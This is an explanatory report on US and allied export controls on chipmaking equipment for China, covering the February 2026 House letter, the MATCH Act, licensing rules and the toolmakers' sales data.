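# The February 2026 House letter on chipmaking equipment for China, and the MATCH Act that followed

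## Chipmaking machines and how export controls on them work

On 9 February 2026 eight members of the US House of Representatives, four from each party, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick about the machines that make computer chips. China buys the best of these machines abroad because it cannot build equivalents. The signatories wanted the two secretaries to press allied governments to control such sales to every buyer in China (Office of Gregory W. Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Chairman Mast Lead Letter*, 2026). On 2 April members of both parties introduced a bill with the same aim, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. The bill would give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls before the US extended its own rules to their companies (Tom's Hardware, *Congress moves to strip the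 DoC of chip-export discretion*). Its fate now depends on the yearly defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026). ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, has the most at stake. In November the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML's China sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). In early December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

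### How a chip is made, and who makes the machines

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. A fab, which is a factory that makes chips, builds the circuits on the wafer layer by layer, and most layers go through much the same cycle:

1. Deposition machines lay down a thin film of metal, insulator or semiconductor.
2. The fab coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, the resist. A lithography machine shines light onto it through a patterned plate, the mask, and a developer washes part of the resist away, leaving the circuit pattern.
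3. Etching machines cut away the film wherever the resist no longer covers it, usually with a reactive gas.
4. Inspection and measurement machines look for defects and check that the new layer lines up with the one below.

A modern 7 nm logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a think-tank paper in favour of tighter controls. A nanometre (nm) is a millionth of a millimetre, but "7 nm" names a generation of technology, not the size of any particular feature.

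These machines and their parts are called semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME), and a handful of companies dominate the market. In lithography, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced type and accounts for 90 percent of shipments of the second most advanced, by the American Enterprise Institute's figures. Japan's Nikon also sells the second type, and Canon, also Japanese, makes lithography machines for less demanding layers. The main companies in deposition and etching are Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, and Japan's Tokyo Electron. KLA, also American, leads in inspection. China's own toolmakers have come much further in etching and deposition than in lithography, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out, which is why so much of the argument in Washington is about ASML.

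Parts matter as well as whole machines. The House letter singles out electrostatic chucks, the plates that grip a wafer by electric attraction and keep it flat while a machine works on it, as a foreign part that Chinese toolmakers need for their own machines. Light sources for lithography come from Cymer, a Californian company that ASML owns, and from Gigaphoton in Japan. The light sources wear out, so a fab needs replacements for as long as it runs the machine. The optics are even harder to make. Zeiss, the German firm that supplies ASML, polishes lenses and mirrors to tolerances below a nanometre. American officials and legislators call machines or parts like these "chokepoints", because China cannot make them in volume at a quality comparable to that of the leading foreign product.

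The machines also need constant servicing, which covers installing, calibrating, repairing, updating or advising on a machine, on site or remotely. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs for this work. A government can therefore try to limit what a fab can do by controlling both the sale of new machines and the servicing of those already installed.

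### EUV, immersion DUV and repeated patterning

The finest pattern a lithography machine can print depends chiefly on the wavelength of its light. Engineers use a simple approximation, the Rayleigh criterion:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus on the wafer. The factor k₁ accounts for everything else in the process, and it cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure of dense lines.

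Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. A laser produces this light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second. Nearly every material absorbs the light, including glass, so the machine steers it with mirrors. The formula gives a limit of about 10 nm for ASML's standard EUV model, which has an aperture of 0.33. According to the American Enterprise Institute, one machine contains over 100,000 parts and costs $150 million to $400 million. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China.

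Deep ultraviolet lithography (DUV) is older, and the relevant kind uses light with a wavelength of 193 nm. In an immersion DUV machine, purified water fills the gap between the lens and the wafer. Water lets the lens focus a wider cone of light than air does, which raises the numerical aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35. The limit is then 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. On a typical 7 nm process, the tightest wires repeat roughly every 40 nm, a half-pitch of 20 nm. This is too fine for an immersion machine to print in one exposure, though an EUV machine can.

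Fabs can get around the limit with multi-patterning. In one version, the fab splits a dense pattern into two or more sparse ones. For example, it prints and etches lines 80 nm apart, coats the wafer again, and prints a second set in the gaps, so that the finished layer has a line every 40 nm. In another version, the fab prints once, deposits a thin film on both sides of each line, and then removes the line, leaving two narrow walls in its place. This method needs fewer exposures but more deposition and etching, so good machines for those steps also help a fab make up for the lack of EUV.

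Repeated exposures take up scanner time. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that the dozen or so most critical layers of a 7 nm chip need two to four exposures each, and that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, does with EUV. An immersion machine that handles 275 wafers an hour, running nonstop, makes at most 2.4 million passes a year. That is enough for 30,000 wafers if each needs 80 passes, or 20,000 if each needs 120. Real fabs fall short of these figures and process many layers on cheaper machines, but 50% more passes per wafer still means a third fewer wafers from the same equipment.

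The extra exposures also lower yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Each exposure has to line up with the previous one to within a nanometre or two, and each extra step is another chance to spoil the layer. If, for illustration, each added step left 99 percent of chips unharmed, only about 70 percent would survive 36 added steps.

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, still managed to sell 7 nm chips in 2022 without any EUV machines. Its next process, at 5 nm, would reportedly cost 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20 percent. The American Enterprise Institute takes those numbers from a hardware news site's report of March 2025, when SMIC had not yet finished the process, so they are weak evidence for what it achieves today. But SMIC's costs are almost certainly higher than TSMC's, and its yields lower. A company would not ordinarily choose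 to make chips this way, but it might if it had state support and no access to EUV.

### Why AI needs these machines

The processors that train and run AI models are large logic chips with tens of billions of transistors. Finer manufacturing fits more transistors into the same area and lowers the energy each one uses, which matters in a data centre with thousands of processors. A maker of AI chips therefore wants an advanced process, and without EUV it has to use immersion machines to get one. Huawei, SMIC's principal customer, is aiming for 1.6 million AI logic dies in 2026 (a die is a single chip cut from the wafer). The American Enterprise Institute thinks China's existing machines can almost certainly print that many. However, its calculation starts from the machines' theoretical top speed, and Huawei also needs memory and packaging to turn the dies into usable products.

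Making memory chips also requires this equipment. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of DRAM chips, the ordinary working memory of a computer, mounted close to the processor. It holds an AI model's weights, which are the numbers the model has learned, and the intermediate results of its calculations. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a commentary critical of the MATCH Act, explains that how fast data moves between memory and processor typically determines how large a model can be, how fast it responds and how many requests it can serve at once. To build the stack, a manufacturer etches tiny holes through each memory chip and fills them with metal, which requires etching and deposition machines as well as lithography. According to CSIS, China's main DRAM maker, CXMT, and its main maker of flash storage, YMTC, rely heavily on ASML.

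The same equipment makes chips for phones, cars and household goods. An immersion machine in a Chinese fab may never make anything that would worry a foreign government, but nobody can tell from the machine alone. Much of export-control law is meant to deal with that uncertainty.

### Licences, lists and end uses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter must determine whether the regulations cover an item, and then whether the particular shipment needs a licence. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* warns against confusing the two questions, because an item can be "subject to the EAR" and still need no licence.

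A licence is the government's permission for a given export. Where the rules require one, the outcome depends on the review policy. Under a policy of denial, BIS refuses applications. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses them unless the applicant shows good reason for an exception. BIS may also apply a presumption of approval, or review applications case by case with no initial leaning.

BIS can attach the licence requirement to a buyer by putting it on the Entity List, which names foreign companies and organisations to which exporters may not ship specified items without a licence. Huawei has been on the list since 2019, SMIC since 2020 and YMTC since 2022, according to Tom's Hardware. Entries carry footnotes that bring in special rules, and footnote 5 matters most for chipmaking machines. This entity-based control applies only to named companies or sites, so an unlisted company can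 still buy items that a listed one cannot.

End-use rules depend instead on what the buyer will do with the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a seller to get a licence for any item subject to the EAR if the seller knows that the item will help make chips at a Chinese site that produces advanced-node chips. "Advanced-node" means roughly the 16/14 nm generation or finer for logic and 128 layers or more for flash memory, while DRAM has its own density test. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. Chipmaking equipment needs a licence even if the seller does not know whether the site makes advanced chips.

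The review policy in that rule depends on who owns the fab. Applicants headquartered in China face a presumption of denial, while a company from the United States or certain allied countries with a fab in China gets a presumption of approval, as long as no Chinese owner holds a majority. In an exception relevant to the dispute with the Netherlands and Japan, BIS considers an American company's application case by case if a foreign-made item does the same job and doesn't need a licence under the rule. This partly addresses the complaint that American firms lose sales to foreign competitors while China gets the machine anyway.

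A countrywide control depends on the item and its destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) puts the item on its Commerce Control List, gives a reason for controlling it, and sets out which destinations need a licence for that reason, mostly through the Country Chart explained in its *Control Policy*. A seller shipping to one of those destinations has to apply for a licence whoever the buyer is, though the buyer's identity may still affect whether BIS grants it.

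### How US rules reach a machine built abroad

US export controls cover American goods wherever they are. An ASML machine shipped from the Netherlands to Shanghai is a Dutch product sold by a Dutch company, so US rules apply to it in only two cases.

One is American content. A foreign-made product falls under the EAR if controlled US parts, or software bundled with them, make up more than a set share of its value, called the de minimis threshold. The threshold is usually 25 percent for China, and 10 percent for a few destinations under the tightest embargoes. For example, if an immersion machine sells for $70 million and contains $10.5 million of controlled American parts, the share is 15 percent and the machine is outside US rules on this test. Bits&Chips (2023) reported that the threshold had kept ASML's products outside US rules until Washington tightened them in late 2023.

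BIS can also set the threshold at zero, so that any controlled American content counts, and it has done so for some lithography equipment intended for advanced-node production. The zero threshold does not apply if the country the machine first ships from has put the same equipment on its own control list. An ally can therefore keep the export decision for itself by adopting its own control. The MATCH Act would give allied governments a similar choice, with a deadline.

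The other route is the foreign direct product rule, which turns on how a product came to be made. BIS has several versions of it, and each has two tests. The product test asks whether the item is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. For chipmaking machines it goes a step further, because a machine also qualifies if it merely contains something from such a plant. A single chip is enough. The chain runs like this:

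- An American company uses its own technology to design an etching machine.
- A fab in Taiwan uses that machine to make a control chip.
- A Dutch toolmaker puts the chip in a lithography machine.
- The lithography machine passes the product test, even if no part of it ever crossed an American border.

Since chip factories nearly everywhere use some American equipment, and modern machines are full of chips, nearly all advanced SME would meet this test. The other half of the rule limits its scope based on where the machine is going or who will use it. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created two versions for chipmaking equipment. One applies where the buyer has a footnote 5 entry on the Entity List, or where the machine is going to a Chinese site that makes advanced-node chips. The other covers a narrower set of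 machines and applies to any destination in China. Both have exclusions for exports from certain allied countries, so not every allied machine bound for China needs an American licence.

### One machine, two buyers

Suppose two Chinese fabs each order the $70 million immersion machine described above from a Dutch manufacturer. Fab A is on the Entity List with a footnote 5 entry. Fab B is not listed, has no listed owner, and makes 28 nm chips for cars. This example ignores the exclusions for allied exporters and any licence the Dutch government might require. The machine's 15 percent American content is below the de minimis threshold, but the machine meets the product test because it contains chips from a fab with American equipment.

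Under an entity-based rule, Fab A's order needs a licence from BIS, because the seller knows that the purchaser is a footnote 5 company. BIS will almost certainly refuse the licence, because it applies a presumption of denial. Fab B is not a listed company and does not make advanced-node chips, so the machine it ordered never becomes subject to the EAR, and the manufacturer can ship it without an American licence.

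If Fab B has an advanced production line and the seller knows about it, the current rule treats Fab B's order like Fab A's, whether or not Fab B is listed. If the seller is honestly unsure, the Dutch machine can still be shipped. An American manufacturer in the same position would need a licence, because its machine is subject to the EAR from the start and the end-use rule covers sites whose technology the seller does not know.

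After delivery, Fab B might start using repeated patterning to make finer chips, or pass the machine on to Fab A. US rules cover transfers within China, so passing it to Fab A without a licence would be a violation, but violations are hard to detect. American inspectors need advance permission from the Chinese authorities, wait weeks or months for a visit, and have Chinese security escorts, according to the text of the February letter published by the Office of Gregory W. Meeks. By the time they visit, the machine has been in China for some time and is hard to recover.

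Under a countrywide rule, both orders need a licence before the machine leaves the Netherlands. The manufacturer does not have to work out who is behind Fab B or what it makes, and a new company ordering in Fab A's place would need a licence too. Neither fab gets the machine under a policy of denial. If there is only a presumption of denial, Fab B can argue that it only makes chips for cars, and BIS has to decide how far to believe it.

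The stricter rule hurts Fab B, if it was telling the truth, and the Dutch manufacturer, which loses a $70 million sale and the servicing work that would have followed. The total harm depends on how many of China's other unlisted buyers are also telling the truth. The entity-based rule relies on governments to tell these buyers from the rest, which the members who signed the February letter do not think governments can do.

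## How US and allied controls came to differ, 2018 to 2025

By the end of 2025, an American company needed a licence to sell an etching machine to SMIC, while a Japanese competitor could in most cases ship SMIC a similar machine from Japan without seeking US approval. This difference developed piecemeal over seven years, as the United States tightened controls on its own exporters, asked the Dutch and Japanese governments for matching ones, and got only part of what it wanted.

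### EUV machines and the SMIC listing

Beginning in 2018, the first Trump administration pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML from selling EUV machines to China, and the Dutch government has refused to allow the exports. The members of Congress who signed the February letter, published by the Office of Gregory W. Meeks, consider this the most consequential restriction so far. They have an interest in showing that pressure on allies works, but the sales record is consistent with their view. ASML reported no EUV sales to China from 2022 to 2024, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), a bipartisan study of the equipment trade by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The refusal covers every buyer in China, and because it is a Dutch decision, it does not depend on the reach of American rules. It did not cover the rest of ASML's range, so Chinese fabs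 could still buy the company's best immersion DUV machines.

In December 2020, BIS added SMIC to the Entity List, but on lenient terms. It would presume denial only for equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm or below, and would consider everything else case by case. Two toolmakers later gave their licence records to the House Select Committee on the CCP. One had applied 196 times by the end of 2024 to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 110 applications, refused 22, and returned or had not yet decided the other 64. The second company had applied 66 times by September 2024, with 39 approvals and 5 refusals. The committee thinks the approved items were very likely not advanced equipment, but this is only partly reassuring because many machines can be used for both old and new chips.

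For ASML and Tokyo Electron the listing meant little, since most of their exports came only under Dutch and Japanese law.

### The American rules of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) went much further. Its controls on machines took effect on 7 October without the usual notice and comment period, because the bureau considered the matter urgent.

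BIS put a list of machines under a countrywide control. The list was narrow enough that BIS expected only 50 more licence applications a year. BIS also introduced the end-use rule, which covered everything else subject to the EAR, from etching machines to spare parts, when it was meant for Chinese sites with advanced production. The rule also covered supplies for Chinese companies developing certain chipmaking equipment of their own.

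The new rules also restricted what Americans could do. A "US person", meaning a citizen, a permanent resident or an American company, needed a licence from BIS to supply or service equipment for an advanced Chinese fab, even if the equipment was foreign and outside the EAR. As first written, this covered an American engineer working for a foreign toolmaker. BIS cited China's policy of merging civilian and military industry, which makes it hard for a supplier to know what a chip is for. BIS generally reviewed applications under a presumption of denial, but considered those for fabs in China with American or allied owners case by case.

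American companies could still sell unlisted machines to Chinese fabs that made older chips. Dutch and Japanese companies could also supply advanced fabs if their own governments allowed it. BIS wrote new foreign direct product rules that month for AI chips and supercomputers, but not for chipmaking machines. BIS called its equipment control unilateral and promised to replace it if an international export-control regime adopted a common one.

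### Dutch and Japanese controls from 2023

After American diplomacy, Japan and the Netherlands each adopted their own countrywide controls in 2023, rather than a common one. Japan's came in July and covered advanced chipmaking equipment, including some of Tokyo Electron's products. Towards the end of the year, the Dutch government restricted exports to China of ASML's three most capable immersion models, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i. The House Select Committee on the CCP believes that these machines can make chips at 5 nm and in some cases 3 nm. ASML replied that a fab would also need advanced deposition and etching equipment, and that the yield "would likely be economically unjustifiable".

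CSIS has since written that neither government can control goods that are not already covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international regime for arms and goods with military uses. This appears to conflict with what the two governments did in 2023. BIS took the opposite view in its December 2024 rule, which relied on allied governments' authority to control important chipmaking equipment.

In October 2023 BIS added items to its own countrywide list and extended the list to Macau and other destinations under American arms embargoes. It also began to require a licence for ASML's older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, but only for a few advanced fabs, such as SMIC's 7 nm site. These models can make 7 nm chips with repeated patterning, but they are also standard equipment for 28 nm production, so a countrywide control would have affected many fabs that make ordinary chips.

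The Dutch government brought the 1970i and 1980i under its own licensing in September 2024, so ASML had to apply to The Hague instead of Washington for licenses to export them. The government amended its equipment regulation again in 2025. Neither change barred the two models from China. In October 2025 the Select Committee still described them as off limits to certain companies but otherwise available throughout the country.

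### The December 2024 rule and the allied exemption

By late 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign machines that depended on American technology. On 2 December it issued the two foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment, one countrywide and one for footnote 5 companies, and added 140 names to the Entity List. The footnote 5 restrictions on foreign-made items initially applied to 16 entries, only nine of them new, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

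BIS then exempted exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. It reasoned that their governments belong to the international export-control regimes and "have the authority to control key SME items of concern". BIS did not require these governments to have equivalent controls in place, although it applies that test when waiving the countrywide requirement for countries outside the 33.

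The exemption depends on where a machine ships from and who owns the exporter:

- A Japanese company shipping from Japan needs no American licence under either rule.
- If the same company ships from a factory in Malaysia to a footnote 5 buyer, it needs an American licence for many of the etching, deposition and other machines that can make both old and new chips.
- A Chinese-owned company shipping from Japan does not get the full exemption.

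This made little practical difference for machines under the countrywide rule, because the Dutch and Japanese governments already had similar countrywide lists. It made a large difference for companies on the Entity List because, according to the Select Committee, no ally had matched the American restrictions on supplying them with tools and services of every kind. American exporters therefore stayed under stricter rules than their competitors when selling to the buyers that most concerned US officials.

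BIS left some room for American sales too. A new licence exception let suppliers ship older equipment to a listed fab that was not making advanced chips, if the fab's Entity List entry allowed it. One company qualified. The supplier had to notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report the installation within 30 days, and confirm each year that the fab was not using the equipment for advanced chips.

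BIS also published new warning signs for exporters, several of which concern companies that might be standing in for a listed one. These include a new customer that shares senior managers with a listed company, or that wants a machine designed for a former customer now on the list. Another warning sign is a building physically connected to one used for advanced production. BIS treats both buildings as advanced unless the exporter can show otherwise.

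### What the toolmakers' sales records show

The Select Committee published its study on 7 October 2025, after an 11-month investigation. It had asked Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron for their sales data, and all five cooperated. Together they account for an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the world market. The figures cover the companies' financial years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. The committee took them as accurate, converted euros and yen at fixed rates, and did not adjust for the financial years ending at different times. Much of the customer data comes from documents that the committee has not published, so outsiders cannot check it.

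Chinese buyers spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. These sales made up 39 percent of the companies' revenue. The share was highest at Tokyo Electron (44 percent) and was 36 percent at both ASML and Applied Materials, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). State-owned companies accounted for 69 percent of the Chinese total.

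The committee paid most attention to customers it calls "restricted". These are companies on the Entity List, on a Treasury list that bars certain American investment, or on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, together with their known affiliates. The label is broader than export-control law, so the memory maker CXMT counts as restricted although it was not on the Entity List. The committee did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law, and each toolmaker told the committee that it complied with export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so.

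Sales to companies that were already restricted at the time went in opposite directions. For ASML and Tokyo Electron they more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, reaching $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion. For the three American firms combined they fell by 56 percent to $786 million. (A note in the study instead has the American sales growing by 16 percent, but the 56 percent fits the revenue shares given in the main text, so the note is probably a mistake.)

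Part of the increase at the non-American firms comes from the lists themselves. YMTC joined the Entity List in December 2022, for example, so an identical order from YMTC would count as a restricted sale in 2023 but not in mid-2022. A fixed list of customers avoids this problem. The committee also counted sales to every company that was restricted by February 2025, whenever the sale took place. On that count, combined sales by four of the toolmakers still more than doubled from 2022 to 2024. (Applied Materials had supplied its data on a different basis.)

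The same count makes the American firms look much less different from their competitors:

| Share of worldwide revenue in 2024 | Two American firms (Lam and KLA) | ASML and Tokyo Electron |
|---|---|---|
| From companies already restricted when they bought | 2% | 9% |
| From all companies restricted by February 2025 | 20% | 19% |

American firms mostly stopped selling to companies once Washington had listed them, but they sold heavily to companies that Washington was about to list. In the clearest case, Lam's sales to already restricted customers fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while its sales to the whole February 2025 group rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that the newer customers had taken over the role of the listed ones. It cannot prove this from sales totals, but several of the newer customers, including SwaySure and Pengxinxu, had ties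 to Huawei's network of fabs. In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company, a rule it later suspended during a trade truce with China. Even in force, the rule would not cover companies that cooperate without owning each other.

This is better evidence for countrywide controls than the gap between American and foreign firms. If the allies had copied the Entity List in full, ASML and Tokyo Electron would have lost some customers in 2023 and 2024, but the companies added to the list in December 2024 could have kept buying until then. The gap is also weak evidence of lost American business in lithography, because ASML has no American rival. Tokyo Electron competes directly with American firms, so its $1.23 billion is more relevant to their complaint.

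The committee argued that the toolmakers do not need China for long-term growth. It quoted Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, who said that if China were excluded, "the fabs would be built somewhere else". KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, made a similar point. Both spoke in late 2022, before the toolmakers became as dependent on China as the study found. China's share of the five companies' revenue later rose from about 25 percent to 39 percent.

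Most of the committee's nine recommendations would widen the controls:

- The administration should use incentives and pressure to bring Dutch and Japanese controls fully into line with American ones. If that fails, BIS should apply the foreign direct product rule to allied machines.
- Countrywide controls should cover all equipment that can process 300-millimetre wafers, as well as other chokepoint machines and parts. BIS would grant licences only where a Chinese company already makes a comparable tool in substantial quantity.
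- BIS should add logic chipmakers to the Entity List from 45 nm downwards, where the existing threshold was 16/14 nm, and allies should stop servicing advanced Chinese fabs.
- Toolmakers should sell only to the final user, inspect the fabs and, where appropriate, fit machines with location tracking.
- Fabs anywhere in the world that use American or allied equipment should not be allowed to use Chinese equipment as well.

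The remaining proposals include more controls on components, more money and staff for BIS, rewards for whistleblowers, and support for American and allied toolmakers. The 300-millimetre proposal is by far the most sweeping. It would affect much of China's production of ordinary chips, because fabs use wafers of that size for chips at around 90 nm and below. The committee suggested that governments might let servicing continue at older fabs that pose no major security risk, to protect the global chip supply.

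### The November hearing

On 20 November 2025 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Subcommittee on South and Central Asia took up the same gaps. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Export Control Loopholes* (2025) lists the witnesses as Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, and Kevin Wolf, a trade lawyer at Akin Gump. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Bill Huizenga, opened with a case that went beyond AI. In the committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2025), he pointed out that less advanced chips power cars, phones and the drones used in Ukraine.

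McGuire's *Protecting the Foundation* (2025) called controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them among the strongest tools the United States has in its technological competition with China. Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025) reported that witnesses warned about insufficient allied controls, weak enforcement and a staff shortage at BIS. The shortage matters most for entity-based controls, because officials have to keep finding new front companies. Huizenga and the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, signed the February letter less than three months after the hearing.

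### Did Dutch sales double twice?

The signatories of that letter wrote that Dutch sales of advanced lithography equipment to China doubled from 2022 to 2023 and doubled again from 2023 to 2024. They did not say whether they were counting machines or money. The Select Committee's study offers a partial check, because it combined ASML's private data on China with the company's published worldwide totals:

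| China's share of machines sold by ASML | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography (older, without water) | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

China's share of ASML's immersion machine sales grew by a factor of 1.7 in 2023 and 1.6 in 2024. For the number of machines sold to China to double each year, ASML's worldwide immersion sales would have had to grow by about 16 percent in 2023 and 29 percent in 2024. The shares therefore support a steep rise but do not establish that the number doubled in either year.

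The letter's claim can hold for 2024 only if "advanced" includes the older 1980i. Chinese orders for that machine nearly tripled that year, while orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero because of the Dutch restrictions. Calling the 1980i advanced is reasonable because it can make 7 nm chips, but the increase was in purchases of a less capable machine. China took 59 percent of ASML's lithography machines in 2024 but provided only 36 percent of its revenue, because it could not buy the expensive EUV models.

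### How much was stockpiling?

Some of the toolmakers told the Select Committee that the surge came from a backlog. Customers elsewhere cut their spending in 2023, they said, which freed capacity to ship orders that Chinese customers had placed in 2021 and 2022. The committee's totals are consistent with a drop in spending elsewhere. Together with China's share of revenue, they imply that the five companies' sales outside China fell from roughly $69 billion in 2022 to just under $60 billion in 2024. But a backlog doesn't explain the jump in orders for the 1980i, which came in 2024, after the Dutch restrictions on newer models, and looks like a switch to the best machine still available.

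Buyers had less reason to fear restrictions on dry lithography machines than on immersion machines. China's share of dry machines still rose strongly, which suggests that Chinese companies were also building a lot of ordinary capacity. But its share of immersion machines rose faster, as one would expect if some buyers were hurrying to buy before further controls.

If 2022 was a normal year, China spent about $15 billion more than normal with the five companies in 2024. Stockpiling can explain only part of that, because the total also includes delayed orders and machines for new fabs. China's share of ASML's revenue then fell from 36 percent in 2024 to 27 percent in 2025, the figure given by CSIS. Such a fall would be equally likely after a burst of stockpiling or the clearing of a backlog. Telling the two apart would require knowing when each machine went into use. BIS asks for installation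 dates under its licence exception for older equipment, but only one Chinese company is eligible for that exception.

### The rules in late 2025

Servicing followed much the same pattern as sales. In 2023 and 2024, ASML applied to BIS for licences to send items to SwaySure, SiEn and its own repair subsidiaries in China, and BIS had approved none of the applications that the Select Committee reviewed. Those applications covered only items under American jurisdiction, so ASML could still support the same customers from the Netherlands. CSIS reports that the Dutch and Japanese governments have also taken discreet steps to limit supplies and servicing for advanced fabs, so they may restrict more than their published rules do.

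The table shows the general position and excludes foreign-owned fabs in China. "Dual-use machines" here means equipment that can make both advanced and older chips.

| In China | American firms | Dutch firms | Japanese firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines on countrywide lists, any buyer | US licence required | Dutch licence required; no EUV sales | Japanese licence required |
| Dual-use machines for Entity List companies and advanced fabs | US licence required; BIS approved many for SMIC | Mostly allowed; 1970i and 1980i barred for some fabs | Mostly allowed; limits on some tools |
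| Dual-use machines for unlisted fabs known to make only older chips | Allowed | Allowed; Dutch licence for 1970i and 1980i | Allowed |
| Servicing at advanced fabs | US licence required | Mostly allowed; US licence for items under US rules | Mostly allowed; US licence for items under US rules |
| Servicing dual-use machines at unlisted fabs known to make only older chips | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

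## The letter of 9 February 2026

The eight House members who signed the February letter wanted the Trump administration to close these gaps through diplomacy if possible, and through American rules if allies refused. A letter from members of Congress has no legal force, so its influence depended on who signed it. Brian Mast, a Republican, chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export-control bills, and Gregory Meeks is its senior Democrat. Bill Huizenga and Sydney Kamlager-Dove lead the two parties on the subcommittee that held the November hearing. John Moolenaar, a Republican, chairs the Select Committee that studied the toolmakers' sales. The other three were Republican Michael Baumgartner and Democrats Greg Stanton and Johnny Olszewski.

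Accounts differ on who led the effort and on the letter's date. The Office of Gregory W. Meeks credits Meeks and Mast, while Reuters' *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026) names Moolenaar and Mast. Reuters and India Weekly date the letter to Tuesday 10 February, but Meeks's office announced it on Monday the 9th and said the members had sent it that day, so 9 February is the better date.

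### The case for countrywide controls

Much of what the signatories wanted was already the administration's stated policy. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huizenga said at the November hearing that President Trump had ordered the State and Commerce departments on the first day of his new term to "identify and eliminate loopholes in existing export controls". He added that the White House's AI Action Plan recommended controls on the components of chipmaking machines, and measures to stop allies from filling orders that American firms had to refuse.

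The letter's argument has three steps. First, allies control some chokepoint machines only for named Chinese companies, and American officials can do little to check where a machine goes or what it makes once it is in China. Second, China is buying these machines quickly and upgrading them, and each delivery is "a permanent loss of American leverage". Third, China is using American and allied parts to build its own machines, which could eventually make the controls irrelevant.

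The signatories did not name the machines they had in mind. In November, McGuire had named two categories on the Commerce Control List, 3B993 and 3B994. They cover DUV lithography machines and other equipment that can make both old and advanced chips. BIS has already identified these machines as chokepoints but restricts them only for certain fabs.

The second step overstates how much leverage is lost once a machine is delivered. No government can recall the machine, but the signatories themselves pointed out that delivered machines "still require extensive servicing". Some leverage therefore remains as long as a fab depends on foreign engineers and parts.

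### How end-use checks work

The first step depends on what American inspectors can see in China. BIS calls their visits end-use checks, and the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* describes two kinds. In a pre-licence check, officials visit the buyer before BIS decides on an application. In a post-shipment verification, they visit after delivery to confirm that the goods are where they should be and that the buyer is following any licence conditions. Officials can check shipments whether or not they needed a licence. If BIS cannot complete a check, it may examine the company's later applications more closely, or put the company on the Unverified List or the Entity List.

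Few officials do this work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists eleven export control officers worldwide, including two in Beijing and one in Hong Kong. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, gave a broader count of 25 enforcement officials overseas when he asked Congress for money to raise the number to 65. His prepared testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026), described enforcement resources as "spread too thin". That is easy to believe with three officers covering mainland China and Hong Kong, though Kessler had a strong incentive to say it because he was seeking a 147 percent increase in the enforcement budget.

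China's cooperation with end-use checks has varied a good deal. The Chinese government allowed none for more than two years before October 2022, according to BIS official Kevin Kurland, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). BIS then set a 60-day deadline, after which it could move a company from the Unverified List to the Entity List if the host government had prevented a check. Affected Chinese companies began asking American officials for checks, Che Pan reported in the *South China Morning Post*. BIS completed more than 130 checks in China in the following year.

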